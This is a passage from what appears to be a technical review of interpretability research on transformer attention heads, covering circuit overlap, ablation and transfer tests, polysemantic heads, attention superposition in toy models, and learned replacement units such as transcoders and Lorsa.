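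Most heads fell outside the shared core, in the parts of a circuit that one task has and another lacks. Li and Subramani tested whether those parts are specialised by removing them separately. For five of the six tasks, removing the part exclusive to a task hurt the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, where the removal eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Even this effect may not be due to heads, because the exclusive part can also include feed-forward blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for addition prompts contained essentially all 28 of these blocks, while those for other tasks averaged 17 to 22.

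The three heads that all six tasks share in Llama 3.2 3B seem to have general jobs. Head 10 in layer 4 puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Head 18 in layer 15 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, often on the tokens that matter most, such as the digits in addition and the names in the name task. Because this head has a similar role across tasks, it would be wrong to label it an "addition head" or a "name head".

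Whether a head is included in a circuit can also depend more on the scoring method than on the task. The circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) found that even one method can return different circuits for the same computation. They studied a copying task much like the one that defines induction heads, in which the model sees A B C D ... A B C and must predict D. They drew tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a control mixture, and ran the search three times on each of these five token sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

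Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only for one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that structural differences alone are not evidence of different mechanisms. They didn't test for specialisation within a head or at particular token positions.

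### What each kind of test shows

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what information the head moves, which depends on the OV circuit, or whether the rest of the model uses that information. Kadem and Zheng describe studies from 2019 in which very different attention patterns led to the same predictions, and in which removing heavily attended tokens often had little effect.

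Ablation shows that the model relies on a head's output for some behaviour. It can underestimate the head's importance if other heads can take over its job. Setting the output to zero can also overestimate the head's importance, because it removes any constant that the head always supplies, which later layers may depend on. Replacing the output with its average keeps that constant, so it tests more directly whether the variation in the output matters.

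In decoding, a researcher trains a simple classifier to read a property from a head's output, such as whether the prompt asks for addition or subtraction. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, though later layers may not use it. In restoration, the researcher ablates a head, then puts its original output back at chosen positions. This can show whether the model depends on the head while processing the prompt or while producing the answer. Because the whole output is restored at once, a successful restoration doesn't show which part of it mattered.

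A head could pass all these tests without representing the operation a researcher named. Quirke (2026) therefore adds a harder test in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. If a head's output carries the instruction "add", moving that output from an addition prompt into a similar subtraction prompt should push the model towards the sum.

Quirke studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, removing a particular set of five heads clearly damaged that task more than the others. Classifiers given the outputs of such a set could identify a prompt's task with 76% to 93% accuracy.

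The weaker tests can mislead, as they do for clock times in Qwen. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%. The head seems to signal which operation to perform. When Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, as expected under this hypothesis.

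But an output from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying something about the prompt in general, and the operation had no effect beyond that of the control. The head is in the first layer and receives only token embeddings, so it could hardly have carried the result of much computation.

Quirke reports nine representative heads or sets of heads. Eight passed the ablation, decoding and prompt-restoration tests, but none of those eight transferred its operation cleanly. For some, the transfer changed almost nothing, and for others it moved scores in the wrong direction or no more than a control did. The controls were a same-operation control, prompts with the same answer but a different operation, and random changes of matching size.

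A negative result is convincing only if the method could have detected a positive one. In Qwen, adding a direction already known to represent a task raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, which is closer to the situation in the transfer test. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the instruction, raising success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. However, this intervention acted on the residual stream rather than on a head, and it worked in only one of three training runs because the other two did not form a compact representation of the operation.

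The full transfer test covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computational task, with 25 fixed-template prompts per task. Quirke reports no complete confidence intervals for the transfers between heads. The test also doesn't show whether several heads together, or the feed-forward layers, carry an operation that could be moved between prompts. For the heads tested, though, the evidence supports a claim such as "the model needs this head to answer questions about clock times", but not the label "addition head".

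## Heads that do several unrelated jobs

Researchers usually name an attention head after what it does on one kind of prompt. The name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, are named for what they do on sentences in which one person gives something to another, and such sentences make up very little of ordinary text. If the same heads do something else on other text, researchers can't find it by studying only those sentences. Kamath and colleagues warn that each label in their diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a head's role on the prompt they studied, and they don't expect the head to have only that role on broader data.

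A head's other roles can affect the task it is named for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Haiku decides where to break the lines of fixed-width text. Some of the heads involved attend from each newline to the previous one. On a wider range of text, the researchers found that these heads sometimes attend from a newline to the string "@@" instead, a marker in files that list code changes. When they inserted "@@" into an ordinary passage, the heads attended partly to it, which disrupted the model's prediction of a newline. That newline had a probability of 0.79 in the original passage. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

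### Early examples

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They passed each item through the model's first MLP layer and a head's OV circuit, then checked whether the next item got a higher score than the rest of the series. They call a head a successor head if this holds for more than half of the items. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

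This test uses only items from ordered series, so it can't show what else a head does. Gould and colleagues therefore tested the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from the model's training data. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and measured how much the loss rose.

Succession, such as predicting "15" after "14- and", accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. The head also completed acronyms, for example by helping the model predict "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". In other cases it copied an earlier token, or raised the score of an item that came later in a series but not immediately next. Another 28.7% of the benefit fitted none of these four categories.

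The acronyms are the best evidence that the head does a second job. Predicting a later item may be only a loose form of succession, because the head's OV circuit generally favours later items over earlier ones.

Also in 2023, other researchers classified about five million rows of attention patterns from a single head in a four-layer attention-only model. The head often attended to the last few tokens, but it also acted as an induction head and linked lines of code by their indentation. To test whether the model relied on these behaviours, they built prompts for each one and, at the relevant position, redirected the head's attention to the start of the text. The share of correct top predictions fell from 100% to 4% for indentation, from 93% to 25% for induction and from 100% to 80% for recent tokens.

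### Inspecting every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to estimate how common such heads are. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 small, using the averaged value vectors of all the heads, joined end to end, before the output matrix. Each feature the autoencoder learns is a direction d_i in this joint space. It consists of one slice d_ik for each head k, and the length of the slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. The head's share of feature i is

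h_ik = ‖d_ik‖ / Σ_j ‖d_ij‖

In a layer with three heads, a feature whose slices have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0 would belong 57% to the first head and 43% to the second.

For each of the 144 heads, the researchers read text that activated the ten features with the highest shares. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

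They checked one case without using the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10 had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. They built a set of test prompts for each task and ablated the layer's heads one at a time. On both sets, removing head 2 raised the loss more than removing any other head.

Two unrelated features are fairly good evidence that a head has two jobs. Even ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has just one, because an eleventh could be about something else, and a head with one prominent job and several faint ones would look the same. Kissane and colleagues accept that their method can't prove that a head is monosemantic.

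The estimate could also be too high. An autoencoder often splits one job into many features, and this one learned hundreds of the form "this token comes next by induction". A person can easily see what these have in common, but might miss a more abstract connection and count one job as several. About 20% of the sampled features had no clear interpretation.

The shares also depend on the arbitrary scale of each head's value vectors, so rescaling heads by different amounts can change which features rank in a head's top ten without changing the model's output. The 90% is best read as a rough figure for one small model.

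The same inspection showed that two induction heads in layer 5 behave differently. Head 1 had features for cases where at least two preceding tokens match, while head 5 mostly needed only one. The researchers changed a token in real examples with longer matches so that only one preceding token still matched. Head 1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

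### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic built HeadVis, a tool for studying single heads on a broad sample of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) used it to revisit two heads that earlier work had named after a single task, and to examine a third that they only partly understood.

**The line-width head.** This early-layer head helps work out how wide a line is by attending from one newline to the previous one. On broad data, it also links parts of words that the tokenizer splits, such as "interpret" and "ability". The tokenizer also splits years from 1000 to 1999, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". These three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

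They then checked whether the behaviours also differ inside the head. They took the token pairs with the largest head output and ran PCA separately on the head's queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed distinct clusters in all three. The researchers had assigned each pair to a behaviour by simple rules about its tokens, without using the PCA, so the clusters are evidence that the behaviours differ inside the head. The researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

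Even the simplest of these descriptions was incomplete. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This limit had not shown up in the attention patterns or the contributions of feature pairs.

Kamath and colleagues had found the answer-selection head on a multiple-choice question, where it attends to the correct option and copies its label. None of its strongest examples on broad data were multiple-choice questions. They included dialogue between two speakers and text that classifies sentiment, and it was hard to tell from the tokens what the examples had in common. PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

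The features were more informative. In each example that Luger and colleagues examined, a key feature marked some content as relevant, a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied it. But the features differed between examples. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers is never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

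To test whether the head treats these features alike, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that then pointed in a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

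Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad job, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they studied only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The angle between two keys can also depend on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates, which weakens the comparison of key directions. Comparing the attention scores that the features produce when paired with the head's actual queries would avoid this problem.

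**The odd-one-out head.** This head attends mostly from and to places, with some people and sports teams. It attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing on. This suggested that the head detects items that don't belong together. The researchers tested the idea on 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in the same country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

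The head's weights help explain the result. In the residual stream, a country and its cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero. The exact query-key similarities depend on the head's internal coordinates, but the sign of each dot product doesn't.

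Many of the head's examples on broad data still didn't fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The researchers traced this to an earlier head, which had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to 0.08. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but well below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries probably wasn't the only cause. Luger and colleagues believe they have found part of what the head does with places, and some of its examples are not about places.

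### Several jobs without superposition

Unlike a single neuron, a head can keep several jobs separate. If a neuron fires equally strongly on poetry and on dice, it adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, so later layers need other neurons to tell poetry from dice. A head of width 64 can write in up to 64 perpendicular directions. If it writes along one of these directions for years and another for split words, a later component that reads only the first will respond to years and ignore split words, without needing information from any other head.

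Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. Superposition can also occur in a polysemantic head, for example if the head has more jobs than its output directions can keep separate. The researchers haven't determined whether it occurs in the line-width head.

They also say that a polysemantic neuron involves superposition by definition. This isn't true if superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, because a layer with fewer features than dimensions can still have features that don't line up with its neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes this and other possibilities but doesn't demonstrate them in a real model. The difference between neurons and heads doesn't depend on this definition, because a head can write separable outputs by itself, while a neuron that fires equally on two things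 can't.

A head has only one attention pattern at each position, so two jobs that apply at the same position can conflict even if their output directions are separate. If the two jobs favour different tokens and give them equal scores, each token gets at most half of the attention. The line-width head avoids this conflict because its three jobs start from different tokens. A newline is never the end of a split word, and neither is the "776" in 1776. The successor head can't always avoid it, as in Gould and colleagues' example of "the First Limited Corporation", which could lead to either "Second" or "FLC".

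### Telling several jobs from one abstract job

A vague enough description will fit any set of behaviours. "Moves relevant information", for example, would cover almost every head. A head's behaviours should count as one job only if a single description predicts where the head will attend on new text and where it won't.

The line-width head appears to handle years separately from split words. Linking "776" to "1" and linking "ability" to "interpret" could both be described as attending from a later part of a split string to its beginning, but this description wrongly predicts strong attention for 1987 to 1999. The features also form separate clusters, and the year features are similar only to one another.

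In other cases, jobs that look separate at the level of tokens can be one job at the level of features. Luger and colleagues describe a head that sometimes performs ordinary induction but, in a poem, also attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream". The query has a feature for the vowel sound at the end of the line, and the key has a feature for a newline that follows a similar sound. The OV circuit then copies the newline, as in ordinary induction. Both behaviours continue an earlier pattern, if sounds count as patterns. Similarly, the heads that attend to either a newline or "@@" may be doing one job, finding the place from which to count characters.

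The estimate for GPT-2 small depends on many such decisions. One head had ten features that each tracked the context of the passage and raised the scores of related words. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but noted that it could also be a general "context" head. Li and Subramani face the same question about circuits that share components, because two tasks may use different features in the same head or the same general mechanism.

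The number of directions a head uses doesn't show how many jobs it does. Ahmad and colleagues describe different singular directions in one GPT-2 head as implementing distinct functions, but a single job can also require many directions, as Luger and colleagues suspect is true of the answer-selection head.

PCA clusters are also limited evidence. Suppose a head's keys are (10, 1) for years and (−10, 1) for split words, and all of its queries have the form (0, q). PCA shows two separate clusters, but both kinds of key always get the same score, q, so the difference between them doesn't affect attention. PCA can also miss a real difference. Two jobs may differ only along directions in which the activations vary little, and a plot of the first few components would then show a single cloud. Luger and colleagues accept both limits and use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them.

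Their plots also include only the token pairs with the largest outputs, so they could leave out a job that the head performs weakly. A cluster also doesn't necessarily correspond to a separate job. A head that copies a few very different tokens could have one cluster for each token, even though it does the same thing with all of them.

Artificial data avoids some of this ambiguity because researchers know in advance which computations are independent. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) reports on transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors that the model has to track. Some heads specialised in one factor, while others contributed to several. Independent computations can therefore share a head even when the model represents their factors in perpendicular subspaces.

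Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test for heads in real models but haven't yet carried it out. A researcher would replace the line-width head with three heads that each perform one of its behaviours, then check whether together they reproduce its output. Heads with different QK circuits are linearly independent, so the match would have to be approximate or hold only on ordinary text.

The researcher would also have to show that the head for years contributes almost nothing at newlines and split words, and that each of the other two heads is similarly limited to its own job. A close match to the original head wouldn't show this, because three copies of that head, each with a third of its output, would match it perfectly without separating its jobs.

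## Computations spread over several heads

A head can do several jobs and can share a job with other heads. Often the heads simply work together. For example, GPT-2 small uses 26 heads to complete a sentence with a name, and we can describe what each group of them does. Attention superposition is the stronger claim that a layer carries out more distinct attention computations than it has heads, by spreading the computations over shared heads. An attention computation here is a pattern of attention together with the information it moves.

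If attention superposition is common, studying heads one at a time would miss the real units. But it is easy to confuse superposition with several heads contributing to the same computation, or with one head performing several computations, each of which it may perform without other heads. Researchers have to count the computations to distinguish these cases, and the early toy models show that it is easy to miscount them.

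### Many rules in two heads

The first toy model appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). It uses skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. They chose rules that share a first token, such as

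- 0 … 1 → 4
- 0 … 2 → 5

A head that attends to the 0 makes errors like "keep … in bay" if it follows both rules, because its OV circuit doesn't receive the current token. When there were more rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads, which the researchers interpreted as superposition.

They did not yet understand the algorithm. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), they reported that two heads are enough to follow a large number of such rules perfectly:

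1. The first head attends from the current token to itself and raises the score of the token that the rule would predict, whether or not a 0 has appeared.
2. The second head attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the opposite of the first head's output.

Suppose the current token is 1 and the first head adds 6 to the score for output 4. If a 0 appeared earlier, the second head adds nothing and the total is 6. If not, the second head subtracts 6 and the total is zero.

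Adding more rules only adds entries to the table that both heads use to turn the current token into a prediction. The layer still does two things: it looks up a prediction, and it cancels that prediction when there is no 0. Two heads could divide this work in the ordinary way, with one computation each. In the trained models, the heads split the rules between them instead. Even so, the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

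Their original warning about studying heads in isolation still holds. Seen by itself, the second head seems to lower the score of correct answers.

### A follow-up that one head could solve

Outside researchers then designed a task in which the correct output depends on two earlier tokens. Each sequence ended in 0 and contained exactly two numbers from 1 to 4, which could be the same. Their order didn't matter, so there were ten possible pairs, each with its own output. A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly.

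The two heads had roughly opposite orders of priority. The first attended to a 2 if there was one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second head's order was 1, 4, 3, 2. Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to the 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to the 4, which it does only when there is no 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise.

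The researchers presented this as a new kind of attention superposition. A critic replied that a single head can do the task. The head attends equally to the two numbers, and each number adds 2 to the score of every pair that contains it, or 3 if the pair is that number twice. With 3 and 4 in the sequence, (3, 4) gets 2 + 2 = 4, (3, 3) and (4, 4) get 3 each, and no other pair gets more than 2. With two 3s, (3, 3) gets 6 and no other pair gets more than 4. The head needs a width of only four, which is enough to keep the four numbers separate.

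The ten answers therefore don't require ten attention computations, and the trained model used two heads for something one head could have done. One of the researchers later accepted that interference between heads isn't enough for superposition. He added that two heads of width one also solved the task, a result the critic's solution doesn't explain. In that case, though, the model may be limited by the width of its heads rather than their number.

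*Gated Attention Blocks*, a project from the same year, also used the term loosely. It applied the term to heads whose outputs reinforce or cancel each other, which can happen even in a layer with plenty of heads.

### Five known computations in two heads

A third toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), avoids the counting problem by fixing the computations in advance. The researchers generated five random OV circuits and kept them fixed. For each training example, they generated random token vectors and five random attention patterns. The model had to use two heads to reproduce the summed output of these five "true" heads, passed through a ReLU. It learned one matrix of mixing weights, which combined the five patterns into two and the five OV circuits into two.

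A little algebra shows what this costs. Let X be the token vectors, A_f the pattern of computation f, V_f its OV circuit, and m_f the pair of weights with which it enters the two heads. Adding up the outputs of the two heads gives

output = Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) A_f X V_g

The terms with f = g are the five computations we want. The other terms are interference, in which the layer uses one computation's pattern to move another's information. The five pairs of weights m_f can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable.

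After training, the five pairs of weights formed a geometry that strongly resembled those in *Toy Models*. Take a regular pentagon as an illustration. If only the first pattern is active at some position, and it attends to a token with vector x, the output before the ReLU is

xV₁ + 0.31(xV₂ + xV₅) − 0.81(xV₃ + xV₄)

If x contains only information that V₁ reads, the other four terms are zero and the output is exact. This is likely when each OV circuit reads little of the residual stream. When the circuits are dense, every term contributes, which fits the researchers' observation that superposition mostly disappeared with dense OV circuits.

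This model performs more attention computations than it has heads, but its heads are unrealistic because the model receives the attention patterns instead of computing them from queries and keys. A pentagon also requires some negative mixing weights, so a head's mixed pattern can contain negative attention, which a softmax never produces. The result shows that superposition would be useful if a layer could form such patterns, but not whether the heads of a trained transformer can form them.

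### Independent factors that share heads

Researchers can also train a complete transformer on data whose structure they know. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built sequences from five hidden processes, or factors, that run in parallel. At each step, three of the factors each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. The model receives each of the 432 possible combinations as a single token, and nothing in the token indicates which symbols it combines.

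Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the five factors separately takes ten. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the model's activations fell to about ten. Each factor had its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines whether the heads divide up in the same way. They don't have to, because the model can update its estimate of one factor as long as the heads' total contribution to that factor's subspace is right, and many combinations of heads give the same total. The study found heads that serve one factor, heads that mix several, and groups of heads that implement a single factor together. The arrangement depends on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process, which governs how the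 influence of earlier tokens fades.

The study therefore introduces effective subspace attention, a scalar that combines the heads' attention patterns with the way their OV circuits route information into a factor's subspace. The simplest case is one in which each OV circuit just multiplies a factor's information by a constant. The total weight that position i gives to position j for that factor is then

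E_ij = Σ_h c_h A_ij^h

where A_ij^h is head h's attention and c_h is its constant for the factor.

Suppose factor X requires weights that halve with each step back, while factor Y requires weights that halve and change sign. The table shows two heads that together produce both sets of weights exactly.

| | Current token | One back | Two back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
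| Attention of head 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Factor X: 6.5 × head 1 + 0.5 × head 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Factor Y: 8.5 × head 1 − 5.5 × head 2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

Neither head's pattern halves with distance, and neither head belongs to one factor. A researcher who studied them separately would probably call both uninterpretable. Other pairs of heads would work equally well, such as one that attends only to even distances and one that attends only to odd ones. These alternatives don't contradict the theorem that fixes the boundaries between heads, because the layers only have to agree on the sequences in the task, not on every possible input.

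Superposition becomes relevant only when the computations need more independent patterns than there are heads. The example needs only two patterns, which its two heads provide. If the heads were wide enough, they could serve fifty factors that need these same patterns. But both heads, and every combination of them, give the current token four times as much attention as the token two back. A third factor that depends on the current token alone would need a third independent pattern, so with two heads it would get an approximate answer at best.

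### Partial contributions to a fact

Heads in real language models also combine partial contributions when the model recalls a fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Nanda had suggested the task as a way to study attention superposition.

The researchers measured how much each head directly raises or lowers the score of possible answers. Since a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, they could also split this contribution between the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of"). They found three types of head:

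- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They raise facts about the subject whatever the question is. One such head raises "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They raise many answers of the right type, such as countries, and their output barely depends on the subject.
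- **Mixed heads** get substantial contributions from both.

MLP layers also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. Suppose a subject head adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". Each head alone leaves "Italy" tied with another answer, but together they give "Italy" 4 and the other two answers 2 each.

Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components each raise the score of the right answer but differ in which other answers they raise. Combined, the components must favour the right answer, even if some don't favour it alone. The paper illustrates this with a test for divisibility by 6, which adds 1 if a number is divisible by 2, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 both score −0.5.

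Such sums are easy to overlook. In their study of the name task, Wang and colleagues measured the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". A head that raises the scores of all names equally does not affect this difference, although it helps the model predict a name rather than some other word.

The case for superposition here is weak. We can describe what each type of head does, the heads are in several different layers, and nothing suggests that any of these layers has more attention computations than heads. The evidence also comes only from a small set of handwritten prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten, and the main measure leaves out effects that pass through later layers. The study does show that "recalls the country" can be a poor description of every head involved, even when it describes their sum well.

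### What would count as a confirmed example

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports indirect evidence for attention superposition in an 18-layer transformer language model. The researchers trained multi-token transcoders, which imitate a layer using learned units that can each draw on several heads. When they restricted each unit to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. The restricted units also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

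In their summary, they report "significant evidence of attention superposition", but they call this particular comparison only a moderate update in its favour. The comparison is good evidence that useful units span heads. It doesn't establish superposition, because we would expect the same result if several heads shared a job without any shortage of heads. The units for induction also relied mainly on known induction heads. The same caution applies to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into small pieces and finds that the pieces in attention layers typically span several heads.

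In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, suspected that some attention computations extend over multiple heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They hoped to find two kinds of example. One is a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear in a few heads together, when those heads attend between the same tokens. The other is a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it is strongly active. They compared this to a feature for Hebrew text that researchers had previously found spread over neurons.

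The heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku break lines carry out a complex computation together, but each is interpretable by itself, so they aren't an example of heads that can only be interpreted jointly. Luger and colleagues also doubt that the existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that real heads do. A confirmed example of such heads would give a toy model something to reproduce.

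Their first criterion may be too easy to meet. The two heads in the table of factors X and Y are hard to read separately and clear in combination, but they perform only two computations, no more than the number of heads. To establish superposition in the strict sense, researchers would also have to show that a group of heads performs more computations than it could keep separate, for instance by finding interference like that in the model with five known computations.

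Current methods could also miss how heads cooperate. Because the softmax makes tokens compete for attention, a head can implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. The two-head algorithm for skip-trigrams and the opposite preferences in the follow-up task both depend on this kind of rule, but Luger and colleagues have so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, which can't reveal it.

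## Learned units proposed in place of heads

Because one head can do several jobs and several heads can share one, researchers have tried to learn better units from trained models. Multi-token transcoders keep the heads' attention patterns but let each learned unit combine them. Low-rank sparse attention trains thousands of small new heads to reproduce an attention layer's output, and adversarial parameter decomposition splits the weights into simple pieces. Many of the units these methods learn span several of the original heads, but it is less clear that this makes heads the wrong units.

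### Features that mix attention patterns

The multi-token transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues predict an attention layer's output from the residual stream at every position of a text. An encoder measures how strongly each learned feature is present at each position, as in a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder then moves these strengths between positions, and a decoder scales each feature's fixed output direction by the strength that arrives.

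To move a feature, the transcoder uses the attention patterns of the original heads. Each feature has a head loading vector, which holds one number per head and determines how to combine the patterns. If a_f(j) is the strength of feature f at position j, m_f^h its loading on head h and d_f its output direction, then

output_i = Σ_f d_f Σ_j ( Σ_h m_f^h A_ij^h ) a_f(j)

The sum over h also includes a pattern in which every position attends only to itself, for features that don't move.

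Suppose a feature has strength 5 at some token and loadings of 0.5 on each of two heads. If the heads give that token 0.8 and 0.4 of their attention, the combined weight is 0.6, so the feature contributes 3 at the receiving token. If each feature could use only one head, the transcoder would need two features here, contributing 2 and 1.

Training minimises the squared error of the prediction, with a penalty on feature strengths that keeps most features inactive. A second penalty prevents features from becoming permanently inactive.

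Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features. Many features had attention patterns that were easy to describe. For example, one feature attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoders usually needed at least twice as many active features to reach the same error.

They also tested whether the information a feature carries is linked to where it moves. They trained features only to reconstruct the residual stream, then moved each one through a single head. These features were harder to interpret than those of an ordinary single-head transcoder, and their error was similar or worse except when very few were active. This suggests that a good unit of attention should specify both what moves and where, as a head does.

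A multi-token transcoder can't explain why a head attends to a token, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments shared at a lab meeting.

### Thousands of small heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, also learn new attention patterns. They train a low-rank sparse attention layer, or Lorsa, to predict the original layer's output from the same input, minimising the squared error. Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, and the 32 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000. At each position, only the 64 most active units contribute in Pythia, and the 128 most active in Llama.

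Each unit reads one direction w_v from the residual stream and writes one direction w_o. Its output at position i is z_i w_o, where

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (x_j · w_v)

The terms of this sum show which tokens the activation came from.

The QK circuits are much larger than the OV circuits. They are as wide as those of the original heads, because narrower ones made the predictions much worse. To save parameters, 64 units in Pythia share each QK circuit, so a layer has 96 QK circuits. He et al. acknowledge that a group of units sharing a QK circuit is almost the same as an ordinary head, except that only a few of its output directions can be active at once.

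Some learned units match known types of head, including induction heads, successor heads and name movers. Others, found in Llama, are for arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 activates all three. Another three units respond to the second number. One is active for numbers ending in 2, one for numbers from 55 to 99, and one for numbers from 38 to 63, so only 62 activates all three.

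In a broader test, He and colleagues had a language model describe Lorsa's units and then use the descriptions to predict when each unit would be active. They ran the same test on sparse autoencoder features and compared the accuracy of the predictions. In 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, and the difference was not significant in the other 15.

The researchers estimated how much of each unit's output came from each original head in Pythia-160M, and counted the heads needed to account for 90% of it. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. This means about half of the units are spread across multiple heads, but the main text of the paper gives the figure as about 25%. One clear example of a shared unit continues repeated phrases containing "you" and draws almost equally on two heads in layer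 5. Both are induction heads, so a shared unit can come from two heads that do the same recognisable job.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Both of these methods train a new network to imitate the attention layer. Adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, divides the weights that the model already has. Researchers at the company Goodfire and their collaborators describe it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they apply it to a 67-million-parameter model with four layers of six heads each. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a remainder:

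W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Part c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the parts can represent mechanisms in superposition.

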